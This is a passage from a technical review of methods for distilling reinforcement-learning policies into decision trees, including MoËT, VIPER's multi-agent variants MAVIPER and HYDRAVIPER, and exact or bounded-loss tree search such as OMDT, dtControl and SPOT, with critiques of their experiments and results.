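These results are good evidence that slanted boundaries help on some control tasks, but much weaker evidence that combining a gate with trees helps, because the comparison includes no plain linear policy or single oblique tree. Vasić and colleagues did include linear classifiers in their supervised experiments, and there the combination improved accuracy on fetal health data. The soft mixture classified 95.5% of cases correctly, compared with 93.9% for a single tree and 91.5% for the better logistic regression.

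### An uneven search

The only setting varied for VIPER was the depth limit. The settings for a mixture are the number of trees, their depth, the gate's learning rate (seven values), the schedule for reducing the learning rate (two) and the limit on the number of passes (three). For lunar lander, the listed values allow 6,174 combinations (7 tree counts × 21 depths × 42 training settings). VIPER was run 10 to 70 times at each of the 20 depths up to the point where it stopped improving, or 200 to 1,400 times in total.

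The paper does not report how many of the mixture's combinations the team ran. Running a quarter of them once each would take more runs than VIPER could have had in total. Trying more students raises the best score by luck alone, and mixtures also vary with the gate's random starting weights. The second test removes the luck from the selected students' returns, but it doesn't give VIPER the same number of attempts. Better settings for a mixture are a real advantage if they carry over to new rollouts, so the wider search doesn't invalidate the results on lunar lander or Acrobot. But it does make small differences, such as the one on mountain car, impossible to interpret.

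The fronts also don't account for size. A mixture of eight depth-17 trees can have far more leaves than a single depth-20 tree ends up using, and extra leaves can raise fidelity regardless of the gate. Comparing students with the same total number of leaves, chosen from the same number of runs, would show how much the gate adds.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments. Later papers mostly mention MoËT in passing. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), for example, describes it as an extension of VIPER.

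### Verification gets slower with more trees

Vasić and colleagues translated hard mixtures for cart-pole into logical formulas and used Z3, an automated solver, to check a property from the VIPER work. The property is that the pole stays within its permitted angle for ten steps from any allowed starting state, under a linear approximation of the equations of motion. The solver searches for a starting state that breaks the property, and if none exists, the property holds. Every hard mixture they checked satisfied the property.

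The hard version makes this practical because such solvers can easily handle comparisons of linear scores, but not exponentials. A soft mixture would keep the exponentials, and Vasić and colleagues leave its verification to future work.

Policies with two trees took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds to verify, and those with eight took up to 336 seconds. The number of trees affected the time more than their depth did, probably because any of the trees may be used at each of the ten steps. With two trees there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and with eight there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion. The solver can rule out most of these without checking each one, but it still has more cases to handle.

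### Whether people can read the gate

A reader of the seven-tree mixture has to compute and compare seven weighted sums of eight features to find which tree applies in a lunar lander state. The gate contains 63 numbers, including the constants.

Individual weights can also be misleading because the variables have different ranges. In the cart-pole rule, the weight on the cart's position is about a tenth of the weight on the pole's angle, but position can reach 2.4 during a run, while the angle can reach only about 0.21 radians. Position can therefore contribute up to 5.2 to the sum and the angle up to 4.3, so position can outweigh the angle near the edge of the track.

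An axis-aligned tree for the same task is less exact but easier to describe. The MoËT paper includes a VIPER tree of depth 2 that first tests whether the pole is swinging left. If so, it pushes left unless the pole leans right by 0.039 radians or more. Otherwise, it pushes right unless the pole leans left by more than 0.037 radians.

Vasić and colleagues did not focus on interpretability, but they suggest that people can easily follow a mixture with few features and trees no deeper than 10. A person can follow one path of ten tests, but usually cannot read several whole trees of that depth. The Pong mixture has 16 trees of depth 21, well beyond this limit. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* points out that software can always list the tests that led a deep tree to an action, but a person cannot work out the action unaided.

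In *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues (2022) adapt MoËT to make it readable. Their main change is a gate that uses only two features, so its regions can be drawn on a two-dimensional chart with a different colour for each tree. They also replace the gradient step with a linear regression that predicts the difference between responsibility and share from the features. They recommend two to five trees with a depth of 2, and they always use the hard version for predictions.

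Brüggenjürgen and colleagues tested mixtures of three depth-2 trees on eight classification datasets. On five of them, the two-feature gate came within about two percentage points of a gate over all features. It was 10 points worse on a dataset about car quality, but 5 and 4 points better on the other two. With the two-feature gate, the mixture beat single trees of depth up to 4 on six of the eight datasets. That comparison has the same imbalance as MoËT's, because the researchers searched 500 settings for each mixture and left the single trees at their defaults.

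Nobody has tried the two-feature gate on extracted policies, where a wrong choice of tree affects the states that follow. The gate might do badly on cart-pole, whose best linear rule uses all four features. A gate that ignored the cart's position could still switch between trees based on the pole's movement, but the trees would then have to keep the cart on the track.

Another approach is to keep the full gate and explain it with more trees. In *SMoSE*, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024) trained a gate and eight linear controllers directly on the reward, without a teacher. As in the hard version of MoËT, the controller with the highest score acts. After training, they fitted a small decision tree for each controller to predict whether the gate would choose it. These trees are easier to read than the gate's weights, but they approximate its slanted boundaries with staircases, which the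 gate was meant to avoid. The eight trees can also contradict each other by predicting that the gate will choose two controllers in the same state, or none.

Even simple controllers can be hard to explain once a gate switches between them. In a task where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, Vincze and colleagues found that one controller mostly moves the arm away from the target. They suggest that it builds momentum for other controllers to use. Although each controller is a short formula, checking this explanation requires looking at rollouts to see which controllers act before and after that one.

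*Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning From a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2022) attaches each expert to an example state from a real rollout instead of using weighted sums in this role. The policy chooses its action based on how close the current state is to these examples. A reader can look at the example states directly, but closeness depends on how the method measures distance across features with different units.

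## Extracting trees for several agents that act together

When several agents act at once, the harm from a wrong action depends on what the others do. Suppose two robots have to guard two doors, one on the left and one on the right. If the first robot goes left by mistake, the second should go right, even if it would otherwise have gone left.

If trees replace all the networks, each tree acts alongside other trees, which make errors that the networks do not. The teachers' Q-values do not account for these errors, because they estimate the return when every agent follows its network from the next step on.

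Let x stand for everything the N agents observe, oᵢ for what agent i observes, and aᵢ for its action. Many training methods give each agent a critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, ..., a_N), which takes all the agents' observations and actions as input. The critic is available only during training. When agent i acts, its network receives only oᵢ, and so does its tree.

### Running VIPER for each agent separately

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, introduced two multi-agent versions of VIPER. The simpler one, IVIPER, extracts one tree at a time. While it works on agent i, that agent's latest tree acts and the networks control all the other agents, as if they were part of the simulator. The weight is the usual Q-gap, with the other agents' actions fixed at their networks' choices:

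wᵢ(x) = Vᵢ(x) − min Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, the other networks' actions), taking the minimum over aᵢ

IVIPER extracts each tree independently, so the extractions can run in parallel. But it never has two trees act together. Under a tight size limit, every tree has to leave out some of its teacher's behaviour, and IVIPER cannot prevent two trees from leaving out the same part.

### How MAVIPER weights states

MAVIPER, the second method, lets all the latest trees act together in its rollouts, so the data include states that several trees' errors produce jointly. Its weight also allows for other agents doing something unexpected:

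wᵢ(x) = average of [Qᵢ(x, πᵢ*(oᵢ), a₋ᵢ) − min Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)], averaging over a₋ᵢ

Here πᵢ*(oᵢ) is the action of agent i's network and a₋ᵢ is the combination of actions that the other agents take.

In this example, two agents share a reward, and each can go left or right. In all three states below, agent 1's network outputs left and agent 2's outputs right. The middle columns give the Q-value of each pair of actions, with agent 1's action first, and the last two columns give agent 1's weight.

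| State | Left, left | Left, right | Right, left | Right, right | IVIPER | MAVIPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split up | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Back up | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent 2 decides | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the "back up" state, agent 1's action makes no difference as long as agent 2 goes right, so IVIPER gives the state a weight of zero and never samples it. But if agent 2's tree goes left by mistake, agent 1 can save 8 by going left too. MAVIPER averages this 8 with the 0 for when agent 2 goes right, and so gives the state a weight of 4.

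Counting both of agent 2's actions equally is crude. If agent 2's tree goes left only 5% of the time, agent 1's choice is worth 0.4 on average. The weights also don't change the labels. In "split up", agent 1 should go right whenever agent 2 goes left, but the label from agent 1's network is still "left".

### Growing the trees together

MAVIPER also changes how the trees grow. In each round, it does the following:

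```
1  for each agent i, draw a sample from the shared data using w[i]
2  repeat until every tree reaches the depth limit:
3      for each agent i:
4          predict every agent's final action in each row of i's sample
5          drop rows where fewer than N - 1 predictions match the networks
6          add one level to tree i, using the remaining rows
```

The trees are still incomplete at line 4, so MAVIPER must predict what the finished trees will output. It follows a row down to the node it reaches in an agent's partial tree, fits a temporary tree to all the data at that node, and uses that tree's output as the prediction. Adding one level at a time keeps any one tree from growing much deeper than the others.

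Line 5 assumes that one agent's correct action achieves little if the others are wrong, so a small tree should use its splits on other rows. With three agents, a row stays if at least two of the predictions are correct. With two agents, MAVIPER drops only the rows where both are wrong. In "split up", dropping them does no harm, because two wrong actions also earn 10. But in "back up", two wrong actions earn 0 and either agent alone could have earned at least 8 by acting correctly, so the row is worth keeping. A dropped row can return in the next round's sample.

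At the end, MAVIPER keeps the best complete set of trees from a single round. IVIPER instead picks the best tree for each agent separately, based on how it performs alongside the other agents' networks.

In games with opposing teams, MAVIPER predicts only teammates' actions, and its weight averages over the opponents' actions. The printed formula for this case does not specify the teammates' actions.

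### Trees beside networks and beside other trees

Milani and colleagues tested both methods in three simulated two-dimensional worlds, with 25 steps per rollout. In physical deception, two defenders must cover a real target and a decoy, while an adversary that can't tell them apart tries to reach the real one. In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three targets without colliding. In predator-prey, two slow predators chase two faster prey.

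The teachers were trained with MADDPG, a method that gives each agent the kind of critic described above. The trees had depth limits of 2, 4 and 6. The baselines were behaviour cloning and fitted Q iteration, and each method ran ten times.

When one tree acted alongside networks, IVIPER and MAVIPER usually performed about equally well. With a depth limit of 6, MAVIPER's trees kept at least 75% of the networks' performance in every world, and so did IVIPER's, except as the adversary in physical deception. The clearest difference was among predator trees of depth 2, where only MAVIPER's came close to the networks' performance.

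Larger differences appeared when trees controlled a whole team. In cooperative navigation, MAVIPER's teams did significantly better than IVIPER's at every depth. In predator-prey, they did so in only two of the six settings. The table shows how often pairs of defenders covered both targets in physical deception, with trees of depth 4:

| Adversary | MAVIPER defenders | IVIPER defenders | Cloned defenders | Network defenders |
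| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAVIPER tree | 76% | 33% | 23% | 93% |
| IVIPER tree | 78% | 32% | 23% | 92% |
| Cloned tree | 79% | 34% | 26% | 92% |
| Network | 76% | 32% | 26% | 90% |

IVIPER's defenders do equally badly against every adversary, so their problem probably lies in how they act together. The features they use also suggest this. MAVIPER's two defenders most often relied on features of different targets, while both of IVIPER's relied mainly on those of the real target. Such a tree can do well when its partner is a network that covers the decoy, but two such trees tend to leave the decoy uncovered.

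The gap may be partly due to the settings, since IVIPER ran for 50 rounds in this world and MAVIPER for up to 100. It also depends on how performance is measured. When Milani and colleagues compared teams by reward, IVIPER, MAVIPER and cloning performed similarly at depth 6, because the defenders' reward depends partly on how well the adversary plays.

In predator-prey, MAVIPER's predators caught prey 2.51 times per rollout, averaged over all types of prey, compared with 1.98 for IVIPER's and 3.90 for the networks. (The paper's summary table makes fitted Q iteration's prey look the best, with 1.11 catches. Its full results give them 2.40, and 1.11 is the networks' figure.)

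To see which changes mattered, Milani and colleagues tested one version of MAVIPER without the prediction step and another with IVIPER's weights. Both did worse than the full MAVIPER in physical deception at depth 4, especially when both defenders were trees. The researchers did not repeat this test in the other environments.

### Opponents that adapt

A team that does well against a fixed set of opponents can also do badly against an opponent that learns its weaknesses. Milani and colleagues tested this by training new adversary networks against fixed pairs of defenders. MAVIPER's pairs gave the new adversary the least advantage at all three tree depths.

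Even an exact copy of good networks can fail this kind of test. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and Swamy, 2024) proves that students can match the experts' value and still leave an agent with an arbitrarily large gain from deviating. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that this can happen even if the students copy every action in every state the experts visit. The data don't cover the other states, and a deviating agent can steer the game into them. Relabelling the trees' own rollouts adds some of those states to the data, but only ones that the trees and their training opponents reach.

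### HYDRAVIPER: coordinating through the data

MAVIPER is slow, partly because it fits temporary trees at every level. HYDRAVIPER, the method in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, coordinates the agents only through the choice of training data. It averages the critics of all the agents in a team and gives each state a single weight for the whole team:

w(x) = V̄(x) − min Q̄(x, a₁, ..., a_N), taking the minimum over all the team's joint actions

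The bars mark team averages, and any opponents follow their networks. CART then fits each agent's tree separately to the same sample.

In the two-agent example, all three states get a weight of 10. HYDRAVIPER therefore includes the "back up" state, which IVIPER leaves out. But agent 1 also gets many rows from "agent 2 decides", where agent 1's actions don't matter, and its tree may waste splits on them.

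HYDRAVIPER saves training rollouts by running fewer of them in the early rounds, when the trees are still poor. After the networks' first round, it counts the rows whose weight is close to zero and runs enough rollouts to collect as many new rows, up to a cap. With 500 such rows and 25 steps per rollout, that is 20 rollouts. The low-weight rows stay in the full table, so the count can only grow, and later trees tend to get more rollouts until the budget runs out. Under the published pseudocode, if no row has a weight near zero after the first round, the trees never collect data and the method becomes weighted behaviour cloning.

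For validation, HYDRAVIPER treats the sets of trees from different rounds like slot machines with unknown payouts. It tries each set a few times, then repeatedly runs the set with the highest value of

average return so far + √(c ln B / n)

where B is the total number of validation rollouts, n is the number this set has had, and c is a constant, usually 4. The second term gives rarely tested sets another chance, while clearly bad ones soon stop using up rollouts.

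Each set first gets 2 ln B rollouts, rounded up, where B is the total rollout budget. With 100 sets and B = 5,000, this takes 1,800 rollouts and leaves 3,200 for the promising sets. With B = 1,500, it uses the whole budget. The traffic experiments used B = 1,000, but the formula would then require 1,400 rollouts, so they must have departed from it.

### What HYDRAVIPER gains

The experiments covered two of the MAVIPER worlds and two simulated road corridors, one in Cologne with three traffic lights and one in Ingolstadt with seven. All trees had a depth limit of 4. The small budget allowed a tenth of the training rollouts. Lower penalties and shorter queues are better.

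| Task | | Networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER, small budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative navigation | Penalty | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 | 144.8 |
| | Seconds | – | 2,445 | 21,189 | 206 | 181 |
| Physical deception | Reward | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| | Seconds | – | 2,017 | 11,782 | 1,174 | 388 |
| Cologne | Queue | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
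| | Seconds | – | 33,841 | 37,504 | 13,652 | 1,865 |
| Ingolstadt | Queue | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 21.9 |
| | Seconds | – | 75,928 | 58,676 | 11,264 | 6,462 |

HYDRAVIPER matches MAVIPER in the first two tasks and is about 100 times as fast in one and ten times as fast in the other. In cooperative navigation, the larger budget adds only 25 seconds, so HYDRAVIPER may have used few of the training rollouts it was allowed.

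In the traffic tasks, HYDRAVIPER has the shortest average queues, and in Ingolstadt it clearly beats the networks. IVIPER does better than MAVIPER on average in both cities, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so growing trees jointly does not always help. All three methods do far better than behaviour cloning, whose trees had an average queue of 169 in Ingolstadt. Collecting states from the trees' own rollouts therefore mattered much more there than how the trees were coordinated.

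The team weight takes more computation as teams grow, because its minimum is taken over every joint action. The seven Ingolstadt lights have 1,944 joint actions. Splitting the lights into two teams left the larger team with 72 and cut the running time by up to 47%, with similar queues. The best split grouped lights when one light's action strongly affected another's Q-value. Random teams gave much less consistent results.

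### When separate extraction is enough

Milani and colleagues recommend IVIPER when only one agent needs a tree or when the agents do not have to coordinate. It also suits trees that describe the networks without replacing them, because IVIPER's assumption that the other agents follow their networks is then correct.

Larger trees also reduce the need for coordination during extraction. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted a separate CART tree to each drone in teams that exchange messages while searching for targets. With five drones and trees of about 1,800 internal nodes, fidelity on held-out data was 97.9%. In a probabilistic model built from the trees, the drones made a coordinated capture in 82.4% of runs, compared with 86.1% for the networks.

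Small errors still add up across a team. If the five trees erred independently, all of them would match their networks in about 90% of steps, but in only 63% at depth 10, where fidelity was 91.2%. In practice the errors cluster, with 68% occurring when a drone had at least three others within communication range, where coordination is likely to matter most.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as a failure caused by agents' incompatible choices, not by one agent's inability to act well alone. A tester can look for such failures by replacing the agents' networks with trees one at a time, then all at once. If each tree does well alongside the other agents' networks but the trees do badly together, their choices probably conflict.

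Some loss is normal even when the trees don't conflict. If each of two trees keeps 80% of the networks' success rate and their errors are unrelated, the pair should keep about 64%. A result far below that is a reason to try MAVIPER or HYDRAVIPER. In a larger team, running the trees in pairs, with networks for the other agents, can help find which agents' trees conflict.

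## When a small tree cannot copy the teacher

Limiting a tree's size can change which strategy is best. Some strategies work very well when an agent follows them exactly but badly when it only approximates them. If the teacher uses such a strategy, the best small tree may do something quite different, and a method that only imitates the teacher is unlikely to find that tree.

PotholeWorld, a driving task from *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, is a simple example. A car travels 50 units along a three-lane road and receives a reward of 1 per unit. Lane 1 has no potholes but reduces that reward by 10%. A pothole appears every 1 to 2 units in either lane 2 or lane 3, and hitting one subtracts 5. The only feature is the car's position. Each step covers at most one unit, so at most one pothole is within reach and either lane 2 or lane 3 is always clear. A perfect driver switches between those two lanes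 and earns the full 50.

Suppose the tree may have only four leaves. Each leaf covers about 12 units of road with about eight potholes, four in each lane on average. Staying in lane 2 or 3 for that long earns 12 and loses about 20. A tree with no tests that always picks lane 1 earns 45. But a perfect teacher never picks lane 1, so VIPER's table has no row with that label and no leaf can output it. Changing the weights or adding more rounds does not add such a row.

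The experiments compared VIPER with CUSTARD, a method that trains a tree on the reward. At small depths, VIPER's trees kept imitating the weaving and got low returns, while CUSTARD's used lane 1. Without a depth limit, VIPER's trees reached a return of 46.3 with an average depth of 6. One version of CUSTARD got 45.4 with a depth of about 1.

A small tree may also be unable to follow the teacher's actions with the right next moves. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka et al., 2025) describes a maze where a robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. It avoids a staircase of walls in one corner and makes poor moves if the robot slips in there. In one cell, it pushes the robot against a wall until it happens to slip into the cell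 above. Imitation would penalise that push, although it is part of the best plan for a tree this small.

The teacher's policy may be hard for a small tree to copy even when some other small tree could earn the full return. Andriushchenko and colleagues found problems where some optimal policy fits in a tree of depth 2, but the optimal policy that standard software computed does not fit in a tree of depth 5. In a crafting task from *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, VIPER and CUSTARD both earned the best possible return, but VIPER's trees had a depth of 6 and CUSTARD's about 4.

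### Exact search against VIPER

To measure how much return imitation loses because of this, one needs to know the best return that any tree of the permitted size can get. Vos and Verwer computed it for a set of small problems in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*. Their method, OMDT, needs a full model of the task, which lists every state and gives the transition probabilities and rewards for each action. It turns the search for a tree into a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

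The main variable, x(s, a), is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Writing r(s, a) for the expected reward, p₀(s) for the probability of starting in s and γ for the discount factor, the solver has to

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), summing over all states and actions

subject to Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The left side of the constraint sums over the actions in s, and the right side sums over every previous state s′ and action a′. This keeps the visits to each state consistent with how the agent gets there. Other binary variables choose a test for each internal node and an action for each leaf, and x(s, a) must be zero unless the leaf that s reaches outputs a. A state that the agent never visits when following the tree adds nothing to the total, so using a leaf on it would not increase the total.

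As it runs, the solver keeps the best tree found so far and an upper limit on how well any tree could perform. When the best tree's performance reaches that limit, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal.

Vos and Verwer gave VIPER an optimal teacher with exact Q-values, so neither a weak network nor poor weights can explain its losses. Both methods had a depth limit of 3, which allows up to eight leaves, and a time limit of two hours on one processor core. The scores in the table are averages over three runs, scaled so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is that of an optimal policy of any size.

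| Problem | States | VIPER | Exact search | Proved optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
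| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | no |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | no |
| Computer network 3 | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | no |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

Exact search beat VIPER on eight problems, tied on three and lost on two, one of them by only 0.01. The paper counts the ties as wins for exact search, which gives it 11. Exact search came within 0.08 of the unrestricted optimum on eight problems, so on those the size limit itself reduces performance only slightly.

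VIPER's clear win was on tic-tac-toe, where it took 21 seconds and the exact search had not finished after two hours. With a depth limit of 3, the exact search had found a worse tree than it did with a limit of 2, which scored 0.61. The best tree of depth 3 must do at least as well as the best tree of depth 2, so the lower score reflects the unfinished search. After five minutes, exact search was behind VIPER on seven of the 13 problems. But exact search also proved its tree optimal on seven problems, and on six of those the proof took less time than VIPER's run.

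### Greedy splitting and imitation are separate causes

VIPER does badly on both XOR and the largest frozen lake, but for different reasons. The scores at other depths help to tell them apart:

| Problem | Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR | VIPER | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| | Exact search | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | VIPER | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
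| | Exact search | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In XOR, each state is a random point in a square. One action is right in two diagonally opposite quarters, and the other is right in the remaining two. The reward is 1 for a right action and -1 for a wrong one, and the next state is random either way. The tree's actions therefore don't affect which states it visits, and every state has a Q-gap of 2, so the weights have no effect. This leaves CART with an ordinary classification problem.

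A tree with three tests can represent the teacher's policy exactly by splitting the square down the middle, then splitting each half across the middle. CART fails to find this tree because both halves still contain the two actions in roughly equal numbers after the first split, which therefore barely lowers the Gini impurity. CART instead picks whichever test happens to suit the random arrangement of points. A tree that is right in a share p of states scores 2p − 1, so VIPER's score of 0.34 means it was right about 67% of the time.

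In frozen lake, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. Each move goes in the intended direction or to either side, with equal probability. Vos and Verwer ran the trees 10,000 times on the 12 × 12 map and plotted their paths. The optimal teacher often goes through the right-hand part of the map. VIPER's tree uses some of its leaves to copy the teacher there, but its paths never reach that part. It has too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left, where its paths do go. The tree from the exact search uses its leaves along the route it actually takes.

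Relabelling the tree's own rollouts does not prevent this. VIPER keeps the rows from every round, so the table still contains states that the teacher or an earlier tree visited but the latest tree no longer visits. The teacher also chooses each action as if it will take the next one itself, as in the example of the driver on the narrow road between two cliffs.

Greedy splitting may still contribute to the frozen-lake result. One could check by fitting an optimal classification tree, for which several algorithms exist, to VIPER's table in place of a CART tree. This should fix XOR. If frozen lake stayed near 0.19, imitation would be the cause there. Vos and Verwer did not run this test, so their evidence for the cost of imitation is mainly the plot of the paths. (VIPER's scores at depths 3 and 4 on this map have the same standard error as well as the same average, 0.19 ± 0.09, so one of them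 may be a copying mistake.)

### A comparison with programs trained on the reward

Larger tasks have no known optimum, but a tree that falls far short of a good teacher is still a warning. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, extracted VIPER trees with a depth limit of 6 from PPO networks. They compared them with DiPRL, which trains a short if-then program directly on the reward. These are average returns over three runs:

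| Task | Teacher | VIPER | DiPRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −62.6 | −67.8 | −79.9 |
| Mountain car | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Lunar lander | 283 | 164 | 260 |

VIPER matches or nearly matches its teacher on the first three tasks and beats DiPRL on two of them. On DoorKey and lunar lander, its return is more than 40% lower than the teacher's. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the performance gap that imitation commonly leaves between student and teacher.

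However, the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Oblique splits could account for some of the difference, since DiPRL's programs test linear combinations of features and VIPER's trees test single features. In Garrido-Merchán's experiments on DoorKey, the choice between absolute and relative positions produced a gap of about this size with the same method. Separating the causes would require training axis-aligned trees of depth 6 directly on the reward, using the same features as VIPER.

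### Allowing a larger tree

The simplest remedy is to raise the size limit. With enough leaves, a tree can copy the teacher's policy closely, so it no longer matters that a smaller tree would need a different policy. If greedy splitting is the problem, a little more depth may be enough, as it was for XOR at depth 4. But a small increase does not always help. On frozen lake, VIPER did better at depth 2 than at depths 3 and 4.

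A faithful copy can be much larger than the best tree. On the three-dimensional navigation task, Vos and Verwer also ran dtControl, a tool that represents a given policy exactly. Its tree had 68 internal nodes, while an optimal tree with seven did equally well.

On harder tasks, trees become too large to read before they can match the teacher. In Farooq and Iqbal's work, each drone's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. Nobody can read trees of that size in full, but one can still count what they test. For instance, 18% of the tests concern the distance to the nearest target and 12% concern how many other drones are within communication range. Such counts show which features the trees use, but not what a drone will do in a given situation. Even a large tree may not match the teacher, since Ringer and Tokic's half-cheetah and walker trees still lost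 about half the teacher's return. The researchers stopped at 1,024 leaves because of limited computing power, so larger trees might have done better.

### Choosing a teacher that suits the tree

Another option is to keep the tree small and change the teacher. Bastani and colleagues did this when they wanted to prove that their cart-pole tree with linear leaves was **stable**, meaning that the pole settles upright. Their first tree was not stable, and neither was the network it came from, so imitating the network more closely would not have made the tree stable. The network had been rewarded only for keeping the pole from falling, not for bringing it to rest.

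They replaced the network with an iterative linear-quadratic regulator, a controller that plans 50 steps ahead using the equations of motion. Near the upright position, they used a simpler version whose force is a fixed linear formula of the four features. A single linear leaf can represent that formula exactly, so this teacher suits the tree much better than the network did.

To prove stability, they looked for a function of the form

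E(s) = sᵀPs

where s is the list of features, measured from the upright position, and P is a table of numbers. E has to be positive everywhere except at the upright position, where it is zero, and it has to fall continuously as the system moves. It then works like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. An optimisation program found a suitable P and the largest value ρ for which E keeps falling wherever E(s) ≤ ρ. This took 3.9 seconds. A method that checks small regions one by one had covered only a tiny fraction of the same volume after more than ten minutes.

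The remedy requires the equations of motion, which the proof requires anyway. The experiment also changed the teacher, the range of actions and the type of leaf all at once, so it doesn't show how much the teacher contributed.

If no such controller exists, one can train several networks and extract a tree from each. Networks with similar returns may follow different strategies, and some strategies need far smaller trees than others. Training several networks multiplies the compute required. It also would not help in a task like PotholeWorld, where every good network would weave, so none would lead to the right small tree.

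### A smaller tree with a bounded loss

The opposite approach is to make the tree smaller on purpose and limit how much value it loses. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for tasks with a full model. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the tool returns a tree whose value from the starting state is within ε of the optimum. When the task is to reach a goal, the value is the probability of reaching it.

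The tool works in four steps:

1. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for a model, finds the optimal policy and its value. The tool can then list several acceptable actions for a state.
2. The tool deletes states where the choice hardly matters, such as those the policy never reaches. It also deletes states where the probability of reaching the goal differs by less than ε between the best and worst possible behaviour from there on.
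3. It grows a tree on what remains and merges leaves where this costs little.
4. The model checker computes the finished tree's value. If the tree loses more than ε, the tool tries again with less drastic simplifications.

In one example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south. The older version of dtControl represents the optimal policy with 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduces this to 21 nodes at no loss. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the robot goes up to the top edge, right to the far edge, then down. This route is slightly riskier than the optimal one because the robot may slide into an obstacle on the way up.

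On 38 standard problems, most with 40,000 to 500,000 states, Kinská and colleagues got trees of at most 15 nodes for 15 problems with no loss allowed, and for 30 with ε = 0.01. These are the smallest trees from 12 settings of the tool. For 18 problems, a single node was enough at ε = 0.01. That node outputs one action, and the system picks at random wherever that action is unavailable. Some of these problems therefore require very little decision-making, which was not apparent from the older trees. In one case, the older version produced a 1,317-node tree for scheduling a group of processes, although every schedule succeeds with probability 1.

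Some of these ideas could help with extraction from networks. One of the tool's weighting options compares the best and worst action in each state, much like VIPER's Q-gap. But VIPER's table has only one label per state, even when two actions are equally good and the network's preference between them is arbitrary. The tree may then use splits to reproduce a preference that has no effect on return. Accepting either action as correct would avoid this.

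But accepting every action with the highest value isn't always safe. Suppose an agent can reach a goal from either of two neighbouring states, or step from one to the other. Stepping across loses nothing if the agent goes to the goal afterwards, so all the actions have the same value. If the tree chooses to step across in both states, the agent moves back and forth forever. For tasks with a goal, Kinská and colleagues therefore normally require an acceptable action to have some chance of bringing the agent closer to the goal.

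The guarantee depends on the model checker, so it is not available for a task that exists only as a simulator. Rollouts can estimate a tree's loss there but can't prove a bound on it.

### Optimising the return directly

The most thorough remedy is to drop the teacher and search for the tree with the highest return. OMDT does this, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Newer methods are designed to search faster.

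Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, alternate between two steps. They compute the Q-values of the current tree, then look for the tree π that maximises

Σ Φ(s) Q(s, π(s)), summing over all states

where Φ(s) is meant to be how often the current tree visits s. These Q-values assume that the current tree will act next, not the teacher, so they take into account what a small tree can follow up. In the main experiments, however, Xiong and colleagues set Φ to 1 in every state. States that the tree never reaches then count as much as those on its path, which brings back part of the frozen-lake problem.

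Xiong and colleagues tested SPOT on nine problems with up to 7,958 states, allowing an hour per run. At depth 3, it beat OMDT on five problems and lost on four. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it won on five, lost on three and tied on one. The largest gain was on a network protocol, where the score rose from 0.05 to 0.64. The paper reports some gains as percentages, which can mislead. An improvement of 506% on another problem is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029. Xiong and colleagues did not run VIPER, so their results don't show whether SPOT also beats imitation on these larger problems.

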